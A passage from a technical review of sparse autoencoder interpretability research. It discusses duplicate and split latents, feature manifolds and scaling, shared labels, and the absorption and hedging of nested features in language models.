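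Dense latents, which are active on many inputs, are good candidates because they often represent something that varies throughout ordinary text. Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense latents that point along the direction of greatest variance in Gemma 2 2B, and changing the dictionary size or L0 did not remove them. Bloom reported very few dense latents in the GPT-2 SAEs, but a few would be enough, since four latents account for all 54 pairs. Measuring the activation density of latent 14149 would be a useful first check.

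The concepts matched to latent 14149 had cosines with it from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the nearest of 24,576 evenly spread latents would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the collisions do reflect some structure. But only seven of the 83 concepts had a match that reached Bal's threshold of 0.50. The four latents were the nearest matches for 22 concepts, so at least 15 of those matches fell below the threshold.

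Bal found the same few latents recurring in three sets of prompts, with 33, 48 and 83 concepts, and took this as evidence that the pattern was not an accident of any one set, but a persistent high-variance direction would also recur. Collisions were more frequent in another set, where many prompts followed the same template with different country names, so the wording of the prompts can affect the count. Bal leaves open whether the cause is opposite features, the estimated directions or a latent that serves many concepts. The study covered one dictionary size at one layer, so it cannot show whether a larger dictionary would have more or fewer of these collisions.

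## Several latents for one feature or one label

A larger dictionary has more room to keep features apart, but training can also give extra latents to a feature that already has one. If two latents are copies of each other, one is wasted. But the latents may instead respond to subtypes that a researcher may want to tell apart, such as Monday and Tuesday, or cover different ranges of a continuous feature, such as the year a passage refers to. No single test distinguishes these cases.

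### Close directions and overlapping firing

The test that takes the least compute compares decoder directions. For each latent, researchers compute the nearest-neighbour cosine, which is the highest cosine between its direction and that of any other latent in the same dictionary. The average cosine over all pairs can serve as a guide to L0, but it can't replace this test because it would hardly change if thousands of latents had one copy each.

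The other basic test compares when two latents fire. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The table shows the expected result of each test in each case.

| Relation between latents | Decoder cosine | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Near 1 | Nearly the same tokens |
| Two subtypes of one feature | Moderate to high | Mostly different tokens |
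| A general latent and a subtype | Moderate to high | The subtype's tokens lie within the general latent's |
| Stretches of a continuous feature | High for adjacent stretches, lower for distant ones | Some overlap for adjacent stretches, none for distant ones |

Whether an SAE is penalized for using two copies of a latent to represent one feature depends on its sparsity method. Suppose a feature has value 5. One latent at 5 adds the same amount to an L1 penalty as two copies at 2 and 3, so the penalty doesn't discourage the second copy. In a TopK SAE, the second copy takes up one of the k places, and in a JumpReLU SAE, it adds one to the count of active latents in the loss. Copies should therefore be more common in SAEs with an L1 penalty.

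The few published measurements fit this expectation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. About 0% of the live latents were near-duplicates at k = 64, 128 and 256.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examined Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had no extremely close neighbour, but some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.97. The one dictionary they investigated further has about 262,000 latents, so even 100 such latents would be only 0.04% of it. One latent in each of these close pairs was dead across more than 250 million tokens, and many of the live ones fired on single digits or letters.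 Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to cover some continuous feature with these latents before the sparsity penalty killed one of each pair.

They found far more close neighbours in an SAE trained with an L1 penalty on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network. A "meaningful fraction" of its latents had a neighbour with a very high cosine similarity, and they suggest that these may be plain copies. This counts against dictionary size as the explanation, because the Inception-v1 SAE had only 7,680 latents. It doesn't prove that the L1 penalty is responsible, because the model and the type of data differ from Gemma Scope's as well as the sparsity method.

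A lower cosine threshold picks up many more pairs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, applied a threshold of 0.7 to more than 600 SAEs and found that similar pairs cluster among the dominant latents, which contribute most to the total activation. The most dominant quarter of a dictionary typically had 1.64 times as many close neighbours per latent as the live latents overall. Researchers who study the dominant latents will therefore find more redundancy than the dictionary-wide average.

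Few of these pairs are necessarily copies, though. On average, 21.5% of pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired. The remaining 63% or so fell somewhere in between.

Zhang and Wang use the name *sharding* for latents that fire in different contexts but have nearly the same effect on the model. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74. They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, and both fired on 7 tokens, for a Jaccard index of 7/366, or 0.02. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the score of the same chosen next word by similar amounts, and the changes across a set of prompts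 had a cosine of 0.94. The two latents are therefore nearly interchangeable for steering, although they fire on mostly different tokens.

Lim and colleagues found a similar separation in their SAEs. They compared the activations of latents that reappeared in other training runs with those of their nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The median correlation was at most 0.03, compared with 0.90 for the matching latent from another run. A close neighbour in the same dictionary is therefore weak evidence that two latents are copies, unless their cosine similarity is very high or they also fire on the same inputs.

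### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Measuring how much of a larger dictionary is new requires comparing it with a smaller one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same sparsity penalty and amount of data. L0 was 35 in the smallest SAE and between 42 and 44 in those with at least 3,072 latents.

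Suppose an input contains a feature at value 5 and the small SAE already reconstructs it perfectly. Adding a second latent for that feature contributes another 5, which raises the squared error from 0 to 25. If the small SAE has no latent for the feature, adding one reduces the error from 25 to 0. Leask and colleagues call latents that contribute new information *novel latents* and ones that re-express old information *reconstruction latents*.

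Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the project used decoder cosine similarity as a shortcut. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the project by Bussmann and Leask, gives the results of adding each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one.

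| Highest cosine with a latent in the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

The 0.7 cosine threshold works well for novel latents but less well for reconstruction latents, since almost a third of the latents it classified as reconstruction also reduced the error. A latent with a cosine of 0.75 to its nearest counterpart still has 44% of its squared length outside that direction, so it can both repeat old information and add new information. Bussmann and Leask call the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the boundary was nearer 0.4, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

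One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, concerns words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE was missing the information that the "make sure" latent captures. On tokens where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

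These counts also give an estimate of how much of the added capacity went into repetition. The larger SAE adds 768 latents to the smaller one's 768. If each old latent had exactly one counterpart in the larger SAE, 768 of the 879 reconstruction latents would be simple replacements. Most of the added capacity would then have gone into new information, with 657 latents for new information and 111 for old. The 111 would be higher if some old latents had no counterpart. This is also the smallest step in the series, and repetition may be more common in dictionaries that already cover most features.

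Random variation between training runs cannot explain most of the novelty. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. Only 6% would therefore have counted as novel, compared with 43% when the dictionary size doubled.

To swap the reconstruction latents, they linked each one to every latent in the smaller SAE with which it had a cosine similarity above 0.7, then replaced each linked group in the smaller SAE with its counterparts from the larger one. Most individual swaps raised the error slightly, and almost all reduced L0. The larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents, which the sparsity penalty favors.

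Decoder cosine was a reasonable shortcut here because, above 0.5, it closely tracked how similarly latents fired in the two SAEs (R² = 0.87). This is compatible with the weak link that Lim and colleagues found within one dictionary, because the sparsity constraint discourages two latents in the same dictionary from encoding the same information on the same tokens, while a close match across two dictionaries is often the same latent learned twice.

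### Splitting and combining

Some linked groups show splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, from the 2023 work on a one-layer transformer. In a larger SAE, it split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text. In their own series of SAEs, the smallest had a latent for days of the week, which split into latents for individual days and some for several days in the SAE with 49,152 latents.

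Whether this is a collision depends on what counts as a distinct feature, as it does with French and German. If "day of the week" is a distinct feature and its general latent has disappeared, detecting it requires checking all the specific latents. The loss may not be permanent, since Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found general latents that declined at middle widths and recovered in larger dictionaries.

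Splitting does not explain every linked group. Some latents in the larger SAEs were close to several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAEs' latents combined features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. If a larger SAE instead has nine latents, one for each combination, the same square activates only one.

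The larger arrangement is sparser, but it produces two kinds of collision. If blue and square have perpendicular directions and equal strength, the blue-square latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it counts as a latent for both under the 0.7 rule. Blue also has three latents, one for each shape. If the shapes are perpendicular to each other too, the blue-square and blue-circle latents have a cosine of only 0.5, so a search for near-copies would miss them. The arrangement also lowers the L1 penalty. When both features have value 1, the penalty is 1.41 with the combined latent and 2 with separate latents.

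Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German and words beginning with E. In a test with 1,000 latents, a language model received descriptions of each latent's components and chose which of five descriptions matched the latent. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

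The components were also similar to latents from ordinary SAEs of about the same size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A latent that breaks down into meaningful parts may also still represent a feature of its own. A model could have a separate direction for Einstein that lies near the directions for science and German, because all three raise the probability of some of the same words.

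A feature is harder to remove when it is divided among more latents. Leask and colleagues switched off up to 50 latents for a concept and scored how well this isolated the concept from others. The scores tended to fall as dictionaries grew, though not at every step. This would happen if larger dictionaries spread the concept over more latents, so that switching off the same number removed less of it. But we can't tell from the scores whether the latents are copies, subtypes or combinations.

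### Curved features

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. In some language models, for example, the representations of the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Interpretability researchers call such a curved structure a *manifold*.

An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can reconstruct every point with four latents, one for each of the positive and negative directions along two perpendicular axes. Each latent fires over half the circle, and up to two are active at once. The SAE can also use many latents that each cover a short arc. This is called tiling, and it can lower the total loss because fewer latents are active at each point.

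Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways latents can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. In *shattering*, separate latents cover separate regions and rarely fire together. In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Five kinds of SAE, trained on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with eight or sixteen times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, mostly showed dilution. Reconstructions of a manifold kept improving as latents were added, even when the latents well outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. To represent calendar years, for example, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade. Several latents therefore together represent one feature, although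 none is a copy of another.

The usual tests can miss these groups, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions and latents on separate arcs may never fire together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, a statistical model that assigns a coupling to every pair of latents. A positive coupling means that two latents fire together more often than expected from their individual firing rates and the other latents, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. Strong couplings of either sign can reveal a group. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings recovered the groups but decoder cosine did not. A simpler measure of how often one latent fires given another also worked. The test covered only nine latents, but a search of a whole SAE without labels also found groups for temperature, colour,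 political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements.

### How curved features could absorb added latents

Tiling matters for scale if one common manifold can keep taking latents that would otherwise find new features. Michaud and colleagues studied this by treating SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. This rules out shared latents and absorption, but it allows the total loss to separate into one term per feature:

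total loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents allocated to it, and L(nᵢ) is the remaining loss when the feature is present, including the sparsity penalty.

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent per feature is enough. An autoencoder with N latents then does best by giving one to each of the N most common features, so ten times as many latents capture ten times as many features.

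For manifolds, a tenth or hundredth latent may still reduce the loss. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. Frequency then drops steeply with rank if α is large, and the benefit of adding latents to the same feature fades slowly if β is small.

At the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it went, since otherwise moving a latent would help. For feature i, that reduction is about βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), the slope of its term in the total loss. Setting this equal for all features makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). Substituting the frequencies gives

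nᵢ = κi^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

The constant κ is the number of latents on the most common feature. Moving down the ranking, the allocation shrinks until it reaches one latent, at rank D = κ^(1/γ). Features beyond this rank get none, so D is roughly the number of features found. The allocations must add up to N:

N = κ(1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ).

When β is below α, γ is above 1 and the sum in brackets approaches a fixed number, however many terms it has. So κ grows in proportion to N, and

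D ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

The exponent is below 1, so the number of features found per latent falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. When β is above α, γ is below 1 and the sum keeps growing, roughly as D^(1−γ). Since κ = D^γ, the number of features found, N, is then proportional to D^γ × D^(1−γ) = D, the number of latents.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 1.25/1.5 = 0.83, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents would represent 10^0.83, or about 6.8, times as many features. Increasing the number of latents 64-fold, from 16,384 to 1,048,576, would increase the number of features about 32-fold, which doubles the average number of latents per feature. In a dictionary of a million latents, about a fifth would represent the most common feature.

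This would be a scaling-related failure in the strong sense, because the average number of latents per feature rises with dictionary size even when optimization is perfect. Reconstruction error would not reveal it, because the total loss falls smoothly as a power of N in both regimes, as N^−β when β is below α and N^−α when β is above α.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. The three-millionth feature occurs about five billion times less often than the first, so even a tiny improvement on the first lowers the loss more than learning another rare feature.

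### Whether real dictionaries are in that regime

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the true α or β. One way to estimate α is from how often latents fire. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency, which fell as rank to the power −0.74 in the 16,000-latent SAE and −0.57 in the 32,000-latent one. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is 1 + α, so if each latent stood for one feature, these slopes would imply a negative α. A negative α is below any positive β, so this would be evidence against the bad regime.

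Similar data for GPT-2 support the same conclusion. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted an exponent of about 1.0, which would put α near zero. However, latent frequencies are a poor proxy for feature frequencies here. If 100 latents tile one common feature, each fires much less often than the feature occurs, which flattens the frequency curve. A flat curve could therefore be a result of tiling.

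Michaud and colleagues also tried, more speculatively, to estimate α from the rate at which a language model's own loss falls with size. This might work if the model's features are what it gains as it grows. Published rates would put α between 0.07 and 0.34.

The estimates of β come from SAEs trained on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, some SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. The slope for spheres of six to eight dimensions was about 0.05, below the lowest positive estimate of α.

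When the points also varied in distance from the centre, from 0.5 to 2, the loss of both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Distance from the centre corresponds to how strongly a feature is present, which probably varies in real features. Michaud and colleagues therefore consider this result the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause bad scaling in practice.

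The Llama results weaken that argument but do not overturn it. Bhalla and colleagues found that manifolds had more latents than their dimensions require, so real SAEs do not always reach the compact solution that the toy SAEs did. But their measure of reconstruction eventually leveled off, and they did not report whether the number of latents on each manifold grew steadily with dictionary size, as it would if these SAEs were in the bad regime.

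In Gemma Scope, the scarcity of nearest-neighbour cosines above 0.97 counts against copies and dense tiling of simple curves, but thousands of latents could still share a feature with more dimensions. On a circle, 26 evenly spaced latents are enough to bring adjacent cosines to 0.97, so heavy tiling of two-dimensional features should have shown up. A sphere in eight dimensions has far more room. With 10,000 latents placed on it at random, a typical nearest-neighbour cosine would be about 0.94, and spacing them evenly would lower it.

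### Many latents with the same label

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counts repeated labels among 722 latents from SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Human experts had written the labels for a project on how SAE latents work together in a language model. They used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents had the same label as at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times, across 18 combinations of layer and component in the two models.

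McCann also measured how well a label identifies a latent. Picking one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

The 82.1% figure combines latents from different SAEs, so it is not a collision rate for any one dictionary. Of the 106 repeated labels, 60 covered more than one layer, and each layer has separate SAEs. The collection also concentrates on grammar, so it contains many latents for nouns and verbs. But some labels did repeat within a single layer and component, with "she" appearing ten times at one site and "he" nine times at one site.

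Latents with the same brief label can fire in different contexts. The experts noted that one "plural nouns" latent fired in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages. A researcher who sees only the labels would treat these subtypes as copies.

Standard scoring does not detect when several latents share a label. A language model reads a label and predicts which passages will activate the latent, and the score depends on how often it is right. "Plural nouns" can score well for many latents that fire on plural nouns, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. McCann proposes comparing each latent with others that fire on similar text. The model would see one passage that activates only the first latent and one that activates only the second, and would use the first latent's label to pick the passage that activates it. A label that fits both latents equally well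 would score about 50%. With eight comparison latents and four pairs of passages for each, this test would take about 32 times as much compute as standard scoring, and McCann has not yet run it.

If a labeller has only K distinct labels, latents should share labels more often as the dictionary grows, because a label carries at most log₂ K bits. Identifying one of 131,072 latents takes 17 bits, but one of 10,000 labels carries at most 13.3. At least 3.7 bits of ambiguity remain, equivalent to about 13 latents per label. The ambiguity is greater if the labels are unevenly distributed.

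The table shows the same calculation for three dictionary sizes. The last column assumes that all but one of the 10,000 labels are each used once, which minimizes the number of latents that share a label.

| Latents | Bits needed to identify one | Minimum ambiguity with 10,000 labels | Minimum share of latents with a shared label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 14 | 0.7 bits | 39% |
| 131,072 | 17 | 3.7 bits | 92% |
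| 1,048,576 | 20 | 6.7 bits | 99% |

These minimums apply even to a perfect dictionary with one latent for every feature. Shared-label collisions can therefore satisfy the strong form of the scaling claim even when the SAE has no fault.

The argument assumes that the number of labels stays fixed. Language allows far more than 10,000 labels, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possible three-word sequences, though most would make no sense. In practice, the limit is how specific the labeller is. In McCann's collection, 73% of labels had three words or fewer. McCann expects automatic labellers to repeat labels at least as often as the human experts did, but has not measured this or compared dictionaries of different sizes.

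## Nested and correlated features in narrow and wide dictionaries

Many properties that a language model might represent are nested. The word "short" always begins with S, and a labrador is always a dog. Researchers call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. SAE training tends to misrepresent nested pairs at any width, but the usual error depends on the width. In a narrow dictionary it is hedging, where the parent's latent includes part of the child feature. In a wide dictionary it is absorption, where the parent's latent stops firing when the child is present.

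### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular unit directions f₁ and f₂, and each feature has value 1 when present. The parent occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on another 5%. The child never occurs alone.

A dictionary that matches the true features has one latent along f₁ and one along f₂. One latent fires when only the parent is present, and both fire when the child is present, so the expected L1 penalty is 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.200.

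An absorbing dictionary keeps f₁ as the first decoder direction but uses (f₁ + f₂)/√2 as the second. When both features are present, the second latent alone can reconstruct them with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.414, the same reduction in L1 norm as with the blue-square latent. The expected L1 norm of the activations falls to 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.414 = 0.171. Since both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, any L1 penalty, however small, favors the absorbing dictionary.

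An ordinary encoder can make the first latent a detector for "parent without child". With the encoder row f₁ − f₂, the latent is 1 when the parent is present alone and 0 when the child is present too.

The average number of active latents also falls, from 0.20 to 0.15, so methods that directly limit this number also favor absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for both L1 and TopK. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect and showed that the L1 penalty falls steadily as a dictionary moves from no absorption to full absorption, so training can lower the penalty at every step along the way. As Shi and colleagues point out, that proof compares dictionaries within one family and does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The proof also does not require superposition, because the two directions are perpendicular.

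Absorption involves two kinds of collision. The second latent counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though it fires only when both features are present. The parent also depends on two latents, so someone who monitors only the first latent will miss a third of the parent's occurrences.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in an SAE with four latents and four planted features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still recovered the other two features. Since the numbers of latents and features matched, having too few or too many latents did not cause the absorption. A synthetic test that plants only independent features would not reveal this problem at any width.

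Absorption was weaker in less regular data but still occurred. When the parent feature's strength varied, its latent still fired alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the child feature appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67.

Width matters because a child feature can absorb its parent only if the child has its own latent. Suppose a parent occurs on 15% of inputs and has ten children that never overlap, each occurring on 1% of inputs. In a dictionary with latents for two of the children, the parent's latent can fail to fire on 13% of the parent's occurrences. In a dictionary with latents for all ten, it can fail on 67%. Absorption could therefore satisfy the strong form of the scaling claim even if training were perfect and sparsity were held constant.

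### First letters in language models

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent feature whose correct value they knew for every input, so they chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations.

Latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", although a probe for the same feature classified that word correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the probe direction was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of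 the "starts with S" direction.

Switching off latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe direction from latent 1085. The model was therefore using that direction rather than other information about the word.

Their detection rule generalizes this example:

1. Find the main latent for a letter. Add a second or third if it raises the F1 score of a combined classifier by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splitting does not count as absorption.
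2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of switching off each active latent on the score of the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest harmful effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

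The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. The cosine threshold is very weak. About one in nine random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would pass it, so the rule depends mostly on the switching-off test. In other respects the rule is strict, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has copied the letter information to a later token.

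They applied it to all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, up to that layer. They also trained L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption occurred in all these groups. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35.

This is the most direct evidence so far for the strong form. Chanin and colleagues plotted the absorption rate against L0 for both widths, which allows a rough comparison of SAEs with similar L0, but they did not match the SAEs on L0 or estimate the effect of width with L0 held constant. Sparsity alone changes how these latents behave. At low L0 they were precise but missed many words, and at high L0 they missed fewer words but were less precise. The comparison also covers only two widths, and Gemma Scope did not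 use the same amount of training text at every width. The direction of the effect fits the mechanism, but its size remains uncertain.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that smaller dictionaries have the opposite problem to absorption, so they may not be safer even if absorption gets worse with width.

Take the same parent and child, but allow the dictionary only one latent. It could point along f₁ and ignore the child. The reconstruction would then miss f₂ on 5% of inputs, for an expected squared error of 0.050. Turning the latent towards the child by an angle θ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent is alone and better when both are present. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the error is smallest when

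tan 2θ = 2p₁₁ / p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features occur and p₁₀ is the probability that the parent occurs alone. Here the right-hand side is 0.10/0.10 = 1, so θ is 22.5 degrees and the error falls to 0.029.

The formula closely matches one of the experiments, in which Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE with p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. For these values, the formula gives an angle of 13.3 degrees, so the latent's cosine with the child should be 0.24 times its cosine with the parent, and they found a ratio of about a quarter.

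The table compares the four dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Cosines with parent and child | Squared error | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, parent only | (1, 0) | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| One latent, hedging | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.029 | 0.158 |
| Two latents, honest | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.200 |
| Two latents, absorbing | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.171 |

When the dictionary has only one latent, mixing features into it lowers reconstruction error. A second latent makes perfect reconstruction possible with or without mixing, but mixing still lowers the sparsity penalty. Widening the dictionary therefore removes the first kind of mixing, called hedging, but introduces the second, called absorption.

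A merging score can miss this change. Suppose a researcher counts a pair of features as merged if some latent has a cosine of at least 0.3 with both. The count is one in both the hedging and the absorbing dictionary, so width seems to make no difference. With a threshold of 0.7, the count rises from zero in the hedging dictionary to one in the absorbing dictionary, so width seems to cause merging. A researcher can tell the two errors apart by checking the encoder weights. Hedging mixes the child feature into both the latent's encoder and its decoder, whereas absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction free of the child and gives its encoder a negative component of the child.

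Hedging can occur between correlated features even when they are not nested. If two features are negatively correlated, a single latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. If they are positively correlated but not nested, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging, because the mixed latent would fire on extra inputs. In both cases, an SAE with a latent for each feature learned them correctly. A stronger penalty does not help with nested features, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it into the parent's latent causes no extra firing.

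To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift as that part moves out. They measured how much of the shift lay in the space spanned by the new latents and subtracted the amount expected from random latents. They looked only at decoders because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder.

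This measure was much higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths, and it never reached zero at any width tested from 128 to 65,536. Changing L0 from about 5 to 200 had a much smaller effect. But part of the decline with width may come from the method, because the score is an average over all the old latents. Adding 64 latents can affect most of a dictionary of 128 but only a tiny share of one with 65,536. Adding the same percentage of latents at each width would be a fairer comparison.

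### Which features an optimal dictionary keeps apart

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) explains both errors with one theory. Assuming an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one, the theory describes which pairs of latents can coexist in a dictionary that no small change would improve.

For two latents, A and B, the condition uses B's relative deviation, which is B's activation on an input minus B's average activation, all divided by that average. It is −1 when B is off and larger when B is on. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range from the smallest to the largest relative deviation on inputs where A is off. With more than two latents, this range becomes a region called a convex hull.

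The honest dictionary fails this test because the child's latent is always off when the parent's is off. The only value is therefore −1, which would require a cosine of exactly 1, but the cosine is 0. The absorbing dictionary passes because its first latent is off whenever the child is present, and the child's latent then fires at 1.414, twenty times its average of 0.071. The range runs from −1 to 19, which includes −0.71. The condition also holds with the latents' roles reversed.

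An optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires only when another does, unless the two have identical directions. Even strongly correlated features can stay separate if each still varies over its full range when the other is absent, and so can mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular directions. Splitting and absorption both turn nested features into mutually exclusive ones, so Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one latent represents "none of the other subtypes".

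A second condition concerns features that the dictionary leaves out. If it has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, an optimal solution must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This mixing is called hedging. As width increases, splitting can continue until each input has its own latent, the limit that Gao and colleagues described, unless many inputs lie in the same direction or the remaining errors are too small to justify another latent.

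*HiPACE* (2026) adds a case in which the sparsity penalty favors merging several children into one latent for the whole family. This happens when the penalty's strength λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of children present at once and α is the size of the part that distinguishes each child from the family. One way to read the formula is that a single family latent saves k − 1 active latents but loses k distinguishing parts, each adding α² to the error. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.28 for ten. Similar children that often occur together are therefore the easiest to merge, and extra latents would not prevent it.

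Dorrell tested the condition on the layer 8 GPT-2 SAE that Bal used. About 3,700 latents were active enough to test, giving about 14 million ordered pairs, and none of these pairs broke the condition on the kind of text used in training. The test is lenient, because an ordinary pair passes if the child's latent fires above its average without the parent's on a single token. The theory also gives only necessary conditions, and it covers L1 dictionaries rather than TopK or JumpReLU encoders. Still, the result fits the prediction that trained SAEs avoid strictly nested latents.

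The same SAE did not meet the condition on French and German Wikipedia or on code. A latent that represents French loan words in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Whether two latents are nested can therefore depend on the text used to test them.

### Changing the objective at a fixed width

If the training objective causes absorption, changing it should reduce absorption without changing the number of latents. Several new training methods provide this test.

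*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries. The first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, as must each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. In the example above, suppose the smallest group contains only the parent's latent. If that latent doesn't fire when the child is present, the group misses an activation vector with a squared length of 2 on 5% of inputs, for an average error of 0.100. If it fires whenever the parent is present, the error is 0.050, so absorption now increases the group's error.

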